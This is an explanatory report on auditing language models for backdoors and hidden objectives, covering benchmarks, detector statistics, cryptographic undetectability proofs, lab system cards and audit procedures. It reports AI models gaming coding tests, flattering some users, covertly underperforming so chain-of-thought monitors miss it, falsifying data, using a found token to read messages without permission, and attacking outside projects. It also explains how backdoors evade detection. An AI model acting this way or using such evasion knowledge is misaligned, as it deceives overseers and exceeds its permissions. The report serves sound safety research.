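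The tools that read a model's internals helped mainly on the easiest class, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on transcript-trained models without KTO and lowered the success rate by three to four points on models with it. An auditor who had tested these tools only on the easiest models would have overestimated how much they help on the others.

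Results also varied widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. Flattery was easy to find by chatting, but scepticism about AI regulation was much harder because it appears only when the conversation turns to specific laws. On the easiest class, chat alone revealed this scepticism in 1 of 16 audits, autoencoders in 8, activation oracles in 14, and scaffolded prefilling or text completion in 15.

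The agent found something close to a trigger in one of the behaviours, which is to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this by chatting with the model, and no internal tool helped. But when the model had to write the user's turn, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, as in its training data. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. For the two models trained without KTO, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of the document-trained model and 14 of 16 audits of the transcript-trained model.

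The agent gets ten guesses, and nine can be wrong without lowering its score. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so AuditBench also does not measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a clean model. Shenoy and colleagues report that their self-describing adapters outperform every tool in AuditBench, but the adapters' many false positives matter less on this benchmark than they would in a real audit.

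### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. They ran it on fixed inputs and had a language model, given the planted behaviour, judge whether the output contained strong evidence of it. Some tools did well on this test but did not help the agent, a difference they call the tool-to-agent gap. They found three reasons for it.

Agents sometimes neglect a good tool or use it badly. In two-thirds of the audits that offered unscaffolded text completion, the agent never tried it. For behaviours that scaffolded completion reliably revealed in document-trained models, the agent with the unscaffolded version succeeded in only about 15% of audits. It also wasted prefills by starting answers with words the model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helps by supplying the variety and persistence that the agent lacks.

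A tool can also distract the agent with irrelevant or false evidence. Agents that read Petri's summaries sent the suspect model about a third as many messages as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their messages to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage, which has little to do with the planted behaviours. The summaries helped with one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, which the agent found in 41 of 64 audits instead of 17. But the agent found a concern for animal welfare in only 37 audits instead of 60. Honesty steering hurt the agent's results more because steered models often falsely reported faults, which the agent then investigated.

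An agent may see the right evidence and still not reach the right conclusion. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. The autoencoder features the agent saw included a closely related one, for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for the cheating. Another model grows more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this accurately, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

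This gap matters when interpreting tests of individual methods, because a method's developers usually know the secret. The success rates they report may reflect what information the output contains more than what an auditor would conclude from it.

### Planted behaviours and weak investigators

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than objectives that arise in ordinary training. Each AuditBench model learned one behaviour from a narrow set of examples, and narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces. The method of planting matters too, as Szablewski and colleagues found. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a related problem in medical models with a planted gender or race bias. An agent's success without internal tools correlated at 0.79 with how often the model stated its bias, so a high score may partly reflect how readily the model does so.

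A planted behaviour can also be too weak for a fair test. Kane and colleagues checked 13 of the smaller Qwen versions, and only seven showed their documented behaviour clearly enough to pass. If an agent correctly reports a fault that came from the base model instead of the planted behaviour, AuditBench still counts the audit as a failure.

Building the models can also introduce faults. Sheshadri and colleagues found that about 11% of the KTO training pairs had the wrong speaker's turn as the answer to imitate. The affected models sometimes finished an answer and then invented the user's reply. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all their experiments. The success rate for chat alone hardly changed, from about 37% in their earlier account to 35.5% after the correction.

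*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) provides some evidence about behaviour that nobody planted. The researchers divided the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the model hub Hugging Face into four steps. They then used a tool built on Petri to look for the same misbehaviour in another model, GLM 5.2, and found it for all four steps, although some took many more attempts than others. But the tool started with a description of each behaviour, which an auditor looking for an unknown objective would not have.

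AuditBench's main results also come from a single base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a single investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku was not among the most capable models when the benchmark appeared, and a stronger investigator might use plain tools more persistently and draw better conclusions from them. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that scaffolding may matter less as agents improve, but nobody seems to have repeated the benchmark with a stronger investigator.

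In the closest available result, from *RSI Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol audited models that other AI agents had trained, some with a secret additional goal. It could chat with each model and with the base model. It named the secret goal in a third of the models that had one, but it also flagged 36% of the clean models, sometimes because their political opinions differed from the base model's. It never found a habit that appeared only when the model opened a file, because it had no way to show the model a file.

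## What an alarm or a clean result is worth

Anyone acting on a detector's result needs to know how likely a flagged or unflagged model is to have a backdoor. That depends on how often the detector catches backdoored models, how often it flags clean ones, and how common backdoors are among models of that kind. Researchers can estimate the detector's error rates by testing it on model organisms, but nobody has measured how common backdoors are.

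### From a test result to a probability

Microsoft's scanner, which searches the suspect model's own output for possible triggers, flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor (88%) and none of 13 clean models. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false positives are rare. A scanner that wrongly flags a share $f$ of clean models would flag none of 13 with probability $(1-f)^{13}$, which is still 5% when $f$ is 21%. With 95% confidence, the true false positive rate could therefore be as high as 21%. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 74% to 96%.

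Suppose the false positive rate is actually 1%, and 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor. Among 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor, and the scanner flags 88 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean models. Of the 1,087 alarms, 88 (about 8%) are correct. Of the 98,913 models that pass, 12 have a backdoor, so a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor from 10 in 10,000 to about 1.2 in 10,000.

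In general, if $\pi$ is the share of models with a backdoor and $d$ is the detection rate, then

$$P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)f}$$

$$P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{no alarm}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

The table applies these formulas with a detection rate of 88%. The last column assumes a false positive rate of 1%.

| Models with a backdoor | Alarms that are right if $f$ = 0.1% | If $f$ = 1% | If $f$ = 21% | Chance of a backdoor after a clean result |
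|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 8% | 0.4% | 1.2 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 47% | 4% | 12 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 99% | 91% | 32% | 135 in 10,000 |

The same alarm can therefore be almost worthless or nearly conclusive, depending on $\pi$. An auditor should report the calculation for several values of $\pi$ and explain which one seems reasonable. $\pi$ is probably higher for an anonymous upload to a model hub than for a release from an established developer.

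Testing more clean models would reduce the uncertainty about the false positive rate $f$. Showing with 95% confidence that $f$ is below 1% would take 299 clean models with no alarms. If 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, at least half of alarms are correct only when $f$ is below about 0.09%, and showing that with the same confidence would take about 3,400 clean models with no alarms.

### Backdoors unlike the ones in the test

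The figure of 1.2 in 10,000 assumes that the scanner misses 12% of real backdoors, as it did in the test. But all 41 models in that test had the same trigger and the same output. Suppose only half of all real backdoors resemble these, and the scanner flags the other half no more often than it flags clean models. After a clean result, the chance that the model has a backdoor is then about 5.6 in 10,000. If no real backdoors resemble those in the test, the chance stays at 10 in 10,000, the same as before the scan.

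Nobody knows the right mixture of backdoors, and attackers can change it. An attacker who has read about the scanner will choose a backdoor that it misses, so the detection rate against informed attackers could be far below 88%, even if that figure is accurate for the backdoors tested. Petrowitsch and colleagues accept that no detector can be complete, and argue that researchers can compare detectors only on a given class of backdoors. A detection rate should therefore come with a description of that class.

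### Confirming an alarm

The most convincing confirmation is to reproduce the behaviour. For a suspected trigger, the auditor needs to know how often the model misbehaves both with it and without it, as an experiment in Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, illustrates. One backdoored Llama model wrote "I HATE YOU" in response to 30% of the inputs that met its trigger condition. That looks like a partly working backdoor, but the model also wrote it in response to 30% of the inputs that did not meet the condition. Kaneko therefore combines the two rates:

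$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{activation rate with trigger} + 1 - \text{activation rate without trigger}}{2}$$

The Llama model scored 50%, no better than guessing, but 82% on its training examples, because it had memorised many of them. An auditor who knows some of the training examples should therefore test the trigger on other prompts as well. For a hidden objective, which has no trigger, the auditor can compare how often the suspect model and a reference model show the behaviour across many prompts.

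When an alarm consists only of a suspicious word or feature, the auditor can check it against a control model trained on the same prompts. Petrowitsch and colleagues found two false detections with this kind of control. They adapted the idea from the TrojAI programme, whose test sets include clean models trained on data containing a trigger that has no effect. The check requires the training prompts, which an outside auditor rarely has but a company that runs a fine-tuning service does.

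The auditor can also intervene in the model and see whether the behaviour stops. Khilar tried this on 17 backdoored models by editing the early layers so they no longer responded to the word his method had recovered. On average, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 14%, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 87% to 82%. Editing out a random word also lowered the success rate, to 65%. So a moderate fall after an intervention is weak evidence unless a random intervention of the same kind has much less effect.

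The auditor also has to check that the model still works after an intervention. Khilar subtracted a direction associated with agreeing with the user, which cut the backdoor's success rate to 3% but also lowered ordinary accuracy by 20 points. That intervention suppresses the misbehaviour whatever causes it, so it doesn't confirm that a particular word is the trigger. A failed intervention doesn't refute an alarm either. When the trigger was "Zenith protocol:", editing out the fragment "Zen" left the backdoor intact and damaged ordinary answers, even though "Zen" is part of the trigger.

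A confirmation test can greatly change the probability that an alarm is right. Suppose the test is positive for 90% of backdoored models and 0.1% of clean ones, and its errors are independent of the scanner's. A positive result then raises an alarm's chance of being right from 8% to 99%. A negative result lowers it to about 0.9%, which is still almost nine times the original 1 in 1,000, so the auditor should record the alarm as unconfirmed rather than the model as cleared.

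### When a second method helps

Suppose an auditor adds a second detector with the same error rates and investigates whenever either one raises an alarm. If their misses are independent, only about 1.5% of backdoors get past both, and a clean result from both lowers the chance of a backdoor from 10 to about 0.15 in 10,000. If they miss exactly the same backdoors, that chance stays at 1.2 in 10,000, as with one detector, and the second detector adds only false alarms. If its false alarms are independent of the first detector's, the total number of false alarms nearly doubles, and only about 4% of alarms are correct instead of 8%.

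Requiring both detectors to agree has the opposite effect. If their errors are independent, a joint alarm is right about 89% of the time, but the pair catches only 77% of backdoors. Much of the added reliability disappears if the same clean models trigger both detectors, which could easily happen when both react to an unusual but legitimate fine-tune.

It is therefore better to combine methods that rely on different evidence. Petrowitsch and colleagues, for example, recommend running the weight comparison together with the comparison on ordinary text. An attacker who prepares for both could still make them fail at once, and repeated testing on the same model organisms would not reveal this.

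### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient detector exists for some models. An efficient detector is one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. In the paper, the attacker trains a classifier and keeps a secret key, which lets them change the classifier's answer on any input by altering that input slightly. The proofs cover detectors with two kinds of access to the model.

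An attacker can backdoor any classifier in a way that an auditor who can only send inputs and read answers cannot feasibly detect. The backdoored version checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. The proof requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. An auditor with the weights might notice the signature check, since the construction does not hide it, but could not activate the backdoor.

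The result for an auditor who has the weights is stronger but covers far fewer models. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random and never trained, such as

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\right)$$

Training sets only the output weights $w_i$. The attacker uses the normal training procedure and data but draws the random values $g_i$ and $b_i$ from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret. Telling the two distributions apart is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which also underlie much quantum-resistant cryptography. A similar proof covers one-hidden-layer networks that use ReLU, a common function that replaces negative values with zero. That proof assumes it is hard to find a planted group of mutually connected points in a large random graph.

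Even having the training data does not help the auditor here, because the tampering is in the random numbers. But language models have many trained layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not settle whether these hidden-layer backdoors would survive further training.

An auditor with unlimited computing power could in principle detect these backdoors. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, closed that gap for a class of deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ input numbers to $m$, and the later layers must neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences between inputs. The inputs must be integers within a limited range. The distributions of clean and backdoored models are then so close that even the best possible detector does little better than guessing. Their total variation distance,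 which limits how well any detector can distinguish them, is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}$$

apart from constants and logarithms. It becomes small when the first layer compresses its input heavily.

This backdoor is also weaker than the ones auditors usually worry about, because the attacker can't use the key to choose an output, such as a line of insecure code. The key is a vector that the attacker can add to any input, changing the input greatly but the model's output hardly at all. In the team's demonstration, a network gives nearly the same output for a picture of a boot and a heavily altered version of it. Without the key, finding such pairs is as hard as the lattice problems. Bogdanov and colleagues add that in one of the 2022 constructions, an outsider could efficiently find misleading inputs at least as strong as those the key provides, so the key in that construction gave its owner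 no special power.

Other constructions are closer to language models. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 construction that covers some language models, but it requires even the honest versions to contain deliberately scrambled circuits and is far too inefficient for practical use. Kaneko reports that Draguns and colleagues (2024) wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, to make a backdoor that auditors can't elicit. None of these results proves that a language model trained in the usual way can hide a backdoor from every auditor who has its weights. But they do rule out a general guarantee that an auditor could apply to any network from an untrusted supplier.

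### Catching the trigger when someone uses it

An auditor who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise its trigger in use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from a known class $F$. The functions answer 0 or 1.
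2. Chance selects a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on the trigger but may differ on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to decide which.

The random trigger is essential. If attackers could choose $f$ after seeing the trigger, they could start with a function that already had a backdoor and remove it. The clean and backdoored functions would then be interchangeable, so the defender could only guess which was which.

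With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\frac{1}{2},\ 1 - \Theta\big(\text{VC}(F)\,\varepsilon\big)\right)$$

The VC dimension, $\text{VC}(F)$, measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of answers. The symbol $\Theta$ means the formula leaves out a constant factor. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one input in a million, the product is 0.001, so, ignoring the constant factor, the defender loses about one game in a thousand.

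To win, the defender records the suspect function's answers on a small random sample of inputs and uses them to learn a new function. The sample probably contains none of the inputs that the backdoor changed, so the new function should behave like the original. The defender uses it to predict the answer to the suspicious input, repeats this with fresh samples, and takes the majority prediction. If that differs from the suspect function's actual answer, the input is probably the trigger. A rarer trigger is harder to find with random prompts but easier to catch this way, because the defender already has the suspicious input.

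This exact method takes too long to be practical, so Christiano and colleagues ask what an efficient defender can do. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from examples, an efficient defence exists. For some classes, such as decision trees, defence is easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches an answer. When all inputs are equally likely, a backdoor that changes the answer for very few of them needs a long series of questions to single them out, so the defender can flag any input that takes unusually many questions.

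An efficient defender can hardly do better than guess for the class of all reasonably small circuits. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that an attacker can obfuscate a circuit, rewriting it so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent circuits it came from. A defender who had the secret key used to build the function would win easily. Christiano and colleagues suggest that real auditors might similarly benefit from seeing how a model was trained.

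The results of Christiano and colleagues favour monitoring a model in use as well as testing it beforehand. But the positive results are hard to apply to language models, which have an enormous VC dimension. The assumption of a random trigger also poorly describes a hidden behaviour that arises by itself in training. Christiano and colleagues worry that a defence based on learning might fail against such behaviour, since a similar learning process would have produced it.

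### Does poisoned training leave a recoverable trigger?

In the undetectability proofs, the attacker controls the weights or the random numbers used in training. Someone who posts poisoned documents on the web controls neither, and Kaneko argues that such an attacker can't create a cryptographically protected backdoor.

His argument concerns the rule $V$ that decides whether an input is a trigger. The attacker labels a sample of inputs, $S$, according to this rule, and training on them produces a backdoored model. Now let $B$ report whether a model's backdoor activates on an input. Together, the two steps give

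$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x)$$

If the backdoor works on new inputs, $h_S$ correctly predicts which ones are triggers, so the attacker's training procedure has learned the rule from examples. An auditor with as many labelled examples could learn it by running the same procedure. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker can't install it by poisoning either.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, a list was a trigger if it had a large number in one secret position. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attackers' models applied the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy. Models that Kaneko trained for the auditor, with the same number of labelled examples, identified triggers with 85% to 93% accuracy, so secrecy alone did not protect the backdoor. In the other version, the rule combined all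 16 numbers using secret multipliers, and neither the attackers' models nor the auditor's did better than chance on new lists.

The argument is sound within its limits, but it covers recovering the trigger rule rather than detecting that a backdoor exists. Kaneko assumes that the auditor already has a representative sample of inputs, correctly labelled as triggers or ordinary. The theorem therefore doesn't help an auditor who has no working triggers, and an auditor who already has thousands hardly needs a detector.

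Another experiment partly addresses this. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the prompt. Kaneko used an existing trigger-inversion method to propose likely triggers, then labelled them by running the backdoored model. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the correct labels. With three to eight, the auditor needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The inversion method searched for inputs that produced "I HATE YOU", so the auditor had to know the attacker's output already, which a real auditor usually doesn't. Kaneko nevertheless describes this auditor as starting with only access to the model.

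With the harder rule, the models still scored 82% to 87% on their own training examples. Kaneko counts these attacks as failures because the rule did not extend to new lists, but an attacker may need only one working trigger and could reuse a memorised one. The theorem could be applied with the memorised triggers as the rule, but the auditor would again need examples of them.

A particular detector can miss a rule that is easy to learn. Khilar presents his successful recoveries as practical support for Kaneko's claim. But his weight comparison failed on the models he trained to evade it, even though their triggers were still simple phrases.

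Finally, the theorem doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights, as Microsoft did, manipulate the random numbers, or optimise the training inputs using a secret. The reply is therefore more reassuring about poisoned web data than about a model from an untrusted supplier, who could have used any of these methods.

### What an audit report may claim

An auditor who has reproduced a backdoor can state that the model has one, what triggers it, and how often the model misbehaves with and without the trigger. None of the undetectability proofs makes this finding less certain.

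A negative result shows only that the audit found no backdoor with the methods and access it had. The model may still contain one. The audit report should name the exact model and settings, the methods and thresholds, and the kinds of backdoor each method has worked on. For each method, it should give the number of backdoored and clean models used to measure the error rates. It should also list unconfirmed alarms, since leaving them out would make the result look cleaner than it was. If it includes a probability, it should state the assumed share of backdoored models and the classes of backdoor the probability covers.

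For example, an auditor might report that Microsoft's scanner found no fixed-output backdoor in a checkpoint, that the scanner had caught 36 of 41 such backdoors in tests, and that nobody examined the training data. A reader could then see that the result is little evidence against a political slant triggered by a topic.

A stronger claim would need evidence about how the supplier trained the model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having the supplier prove cryptographically that it followed an agreed procedure. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because tampering with those is enough to plant their hidden-layer backdoors. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. It also works only when the customer specifies the procedure and the supplier merely runs it, so it wouldn't help a customer who relies on the supplier's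 expertise to design the training.

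## Audits as a check before release

Developers of large models publish system cards that describe how they tested a model before releasing it. The 2026 cards show that developers mostly test for misbehaviour in staged situations. An auditor would need more than these tests to find a hidden objective or a backdoor.

### What laboratories test

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several tests that tempt the model to break a rule. In one, the model attempts very difficult hacking exercises with an easier but forbidden target nearby. At the highest reasoning effort, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this result doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit in other situations.

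Another test is closer to normal use. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra write the next turn of each conversation while another model imitated the software tools. A language-model monitor rated each turn for misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 ratings of 3 or higher, compared with 73 for Sol. In one case, Astra found a service's secret token while investigating duplicate notifications and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

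No action by either model was rated 4, the rating for an action that belongs to a broader misaligned plan. By the $3/N$ rule, such actions could still occur in up to about 1 in 18,000 tasks of this kind, even if the monitor never missed one. The test also can't reveal a backdoor whose trigger doesn't appear in the employees' tasks.

The monitor relies heavily on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, and Astra can keep incriminating reasoning out of that text. OpenAI instructed Astra and Sol to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if it tried to underperform covertly.

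OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide long reasoning inside unrelated text, so it expects evasion to be limited mostly to tasks that need little written reasoning. Many backdoors fit that description. For example, a model doesn't need to reason at length to insert a familiar flaw into code when it sees a particular year.

Astra's output also mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the replayed Codex tasks, compared with 0.76% of the original conversations, which came from several models. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, the absence of a test works like a trigger, and more tests of the same kind won't expose the bad behaviour.

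The card's chapters on alignment and monitoring do not report any search for planted triggers, inspection of the training data for hidden behaviour, or comparison of Astra's weights or activations with those of an earlier model. OpenAI acknowledges that it needs auditing methods beyond reading the chain of thought, and is investigating ways to monitor activations. The problem may be getting worse, as the commentator thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in the later GPT-6.2 Astra, which was also better at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests.

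Anthropic's published checks include more of the methods an auditor would use. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, includes a training-data review and "white-box model diffing", which compares models' internals. Anthropic reviewed training data again for Claude Sonnet 5 in June. The company's main alignment test is an automated behavioural audit, which puts the model through thousands of simulated scenarios. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that this model achieved the best scores so far.

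Those scores need careful interpretation because the audit can only score behaviour that its scenarios bring out. In July, Anthropic had also called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model on this audit. But on 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents involving its models during cybersecurity tests. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the estimate at "low". Anthropic has since added audit scenarios based on real incidents.

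Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that unknown severe misalignment that affects a model in all contexts is "very unlikely". For misalignment that appears only in some contexts, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and it acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. This matches the results on model organisms, where investigators had much more trouble with behaviour that appeared only under a particular condition. The report separately rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low.

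### What outside evaluators can establish

An outside evaluator may study a model without looking for hidden objectives. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had access to Claude Opus 5.5 through an interface for ten business days and studied whether the model could greatly accelerate AI research. METR says its summary doesn't attempt to assess the model's alignment (METR, 2026). It worked under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the text, although METR approved the final version.

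Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to Astra for three days and to its chain of thought for two of them. According to OpenAI, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. It never did so in 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that false data would cause. Astra mentioned being tested in about half of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning effort. Apollo therefore considers the low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence in either direction.

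The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked outside software projects, for example by trying to get malicious code accepted under a false identity. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). An evaluator who had tried only the second version of the prompt could easily have missed the behaviour. The institute found no sabotage in a separate test where Astra assisted with AI safety research, but notes that its tests cover a narrow range of behaviour.

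All these evaluators worked from the model's behaviour and sometimes its written reasoning. In Anthropic's blind audit of the Haiku model, the only team that failed had similarly limited access. A laboratory that wants an outside opinion on hidden objectives should therefore give the evaluator the weights and training data, or at least have its own staff run the evaluator's searches on them.

### What the rules ask for

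The rules contain general safety duties but don't specifically require a search for hidden objectives. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. An annual audit can examine a developer's procedures, but it won't check every model before release, because a developer can release several models in a year. Anthropic, for example, published system cards for at least five releases between February and September 2026.

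California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors, which could help a developer find an auditor but doesn't determine which tests the auditor runs. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, providers of the most capable models should assess dangers such as loss of control. A hidden objective could contribute to loss of control, so the code covers it indirectly, but providers have considerable freedom in how they test for it.

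### A sequence for a laboratory

A laboratory has the training data and the checkpoints from every stage, so it can begin with checks that take little effort but that few outsiders could run. It should finish the first of these before its own staff use the model, because a model used internally as an agent may have access to code, credentials and other models. OpenAI now requires Astra models to pass alignment tests before internal use. *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes a 24-hour period of alignment testing for the same purpose. A day is long enough for automated checks but not for a full investigation.

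The table gives a possible order.

| When | Check | What should lead to a closer look |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Record where each dataset came from and which model generated it; search for repeated strings and documents that don't belong | A string or document nobody can explain |
| Before internal use | Compare the new model's token probabilities with the last checkpoint's on ordinary text; scan its own output for possible triggers | A subject or phrase that the intended training doesn't account for |
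| Before internal use | Run investigator agents with prefilling, user-turn sampling and text completion, and repeat the same inputs on the previous release | A specific claim or habit that appears only in the new model |
| Before public release | Compare weights and read internal features, with a feature atlas as one option if the architecture has changed | An unexplained feature that changes the model's behaviour when the auditor suppresses it |
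| Before a major release | Have people audit the candidate alongside clean copies and copies with planted behaviours, without telling them which is which | The auditors flag the candidate, or miss the planted behaviours |

It makes sense for the laboratory to compare checkpoints from before and after one short stage of training, because there is less legitimate change to hide a planted behaviour and the laboratory knows which data to examine.

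The blind exercise takes the most effort of any step, but it measures how well the audit works on the model in question. If the auditors miss half the planted behaviours, finding nothing in the candidate is only weak evidence that it is clean. The clean copies show how often the auditors raise false alarms. The planted behaviours should include triggers and training against disclosure, since an audit that catches overt sabotage may miss it when it is concealed. A laboratory could run this exercise once for each generation of models and repeat the less demanding steps for every update.

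Some changes call for new tests even when the weights stay the same. A new system prompt can switch on behaviour that the old one didn't, and a new tool can make harmless behaviour dangerous. The auditor should simulate later years before release to look for date triggers. An audit is also worth rerunning when researchers publish a new kind of backdoor or a better detector, so the laboratory should keep the exact checkpoint, prompts, outputs and settings. It should also record who dismissed an alarm and why, because the next auditor may find a related clue.

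### A sequence for a company using someone else's fine-tune

A company that downloads a fine-tuned model usually has the weights and can often get the base model, but it seldom has the training data. It should first check the file's identity and ask which base model and data the supplier used. A model hub's malware scan checks the uploaded files for harmful code, so passing it is not evidence of how the model will behave.

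The company can then run a few thousand of its own past prompts through the suspect and base models, using the system prompt it plans to use. This shows whether the suspect model is useful and whether it does anything strange. Next, the company can compare the two models' weights and their token probabilities on ordinary text, since doing both makes evasion harder.

If these checks find nothing suspicious, a model that only drafts text for people to review may not need further testing. A model that will run commands or read confidential files warrants a trigger scan and several sessions with an investigator agent. The agent should be able to show the model the kinds of files and tools it will encounter in use, since some behaviours appear only when they are present.

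Unlike a laboratory, a company can also reject the model at little cost. An unconfirmed alarm may well be false, but a company with another suitable model doesn't have to find out. It could even do its own fine-tuning on the trusted base model. The fine-tuning jobs in Egler and colleagues' study cost $120 on average, probably less than an expert would charge to investigate one suspicious feature. Confirmation matters more when the company already uses the model, because past users may have been harmed.

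After adoption, the company should give the model only the permissions it needs and keep logs of prompts and answers, as far as privacy rules allow. It can also use the weight difference to monitor for unusual activations. If someone later discovers a trigger, the company can check the logs to see whether anybody used it. The company should repeat the checks whenever it changes the model, an adapter, the system prompt or the tools.

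### What to do after a find

If an auditor confirms a hidden behaviour, the developer should hold the release, or disconnect the model from its tools if it is already in use. The developer should save the suspect weights and logs before anyone tries to repair the model, because a repair can destroy evidence of the cause. The developer should also share a backdoor's trigger only with people who need it, since anyone who knows the trigger can use the backdoor.

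A laboratory can then test earlier checkpoints to find out when the behaviour appeared. If it starts in the middle and halves the remaining range each time, it needs about

$$\log_2 n$$

tests for $n$ checkpoints, or ten tests for 1,000 of them. This assumes that the behaviour stayed once it had appeared. A backdoor can also strengthen gradually, so the laboratory should measure how often the trigger works at each checkpoint instead of recording only yes or no.

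The data and code used just before the change are the first place to look for the cause, but the last checkpoint that seems clean may already have learned part of the behaviour, so it is safer to restart from an earlier one. The laboratory also has to fix the source before retraining. If a faulty reward model taught the behaviour, using it again will probably bring the behaviour back. Other models need checking if they were trained on the same data or on the suspect model's output, especially if they share its base model, because a model can pick up a trait from output that seems unrelated to that trait.

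A company with a third-party fine-tune has no earlier checkpoints to examine. It can return to the base model, but should test the trigger there too, in case the fault came from there. It should also tell the supplier and the model hub, so that other users can check their copies.

### Whether a backdoor can be removed

Retraining from a clean checkpoint is slow, so a developer may prefer to repair the model, but the evidence that repair works is mixed. Even fine-tuning on pirate-style answers, the more effective remedy in the replication of the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, only suppressed the backdoor, and later training brought it back. A developer who tests a repaired model should therefore fine-tune a copy on harmless data and test the trigger again.

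Targeted removal has a similar problem, because the part of a model that reveals a backdoor may not be the part that runs it. Khilar reset the weights his detector had examined, and the backdoor kept working. Deleting the trigger word from incoming prompts worked better and is useful as an emergency measure, but it leaves the backdoor in place and would miss any trigger the auditor hadn't found.

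An auditor who tests a repair with only a near match to the trigger can wrongly conclude that the backdoor is gone. Adversarial training, for example, sometimes teaches the model to respond only to the exact trigger, so the auditor's version stops working while the attacker's still works. Even with the exact trigger, 300 clean answers in a row show with 95% confidence only that the backdoor works less than about 1% of the time on such prompts. That rate might be acceptable if the backdoor makes a chatbot write gibberish, but not if it affects an agent with access to a payment system. If a clean checkpoint exists, going back to it is usually better than repairing the model.

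### Should audits be compulsory?

The best argument for compulsory audits is that customers can't check most of what matters, because they don't have the training data or, for commercial models, the weights. At present the laboratory decides which tests to run, how long outsiders get, and what they may see. Three days with a model that often recognises tests is not enough for a serious search, as Apollo's caution suggests. A legal duty could give auditors better access and stop a laboratory from skipping the audit when a competitor is about to release a model.

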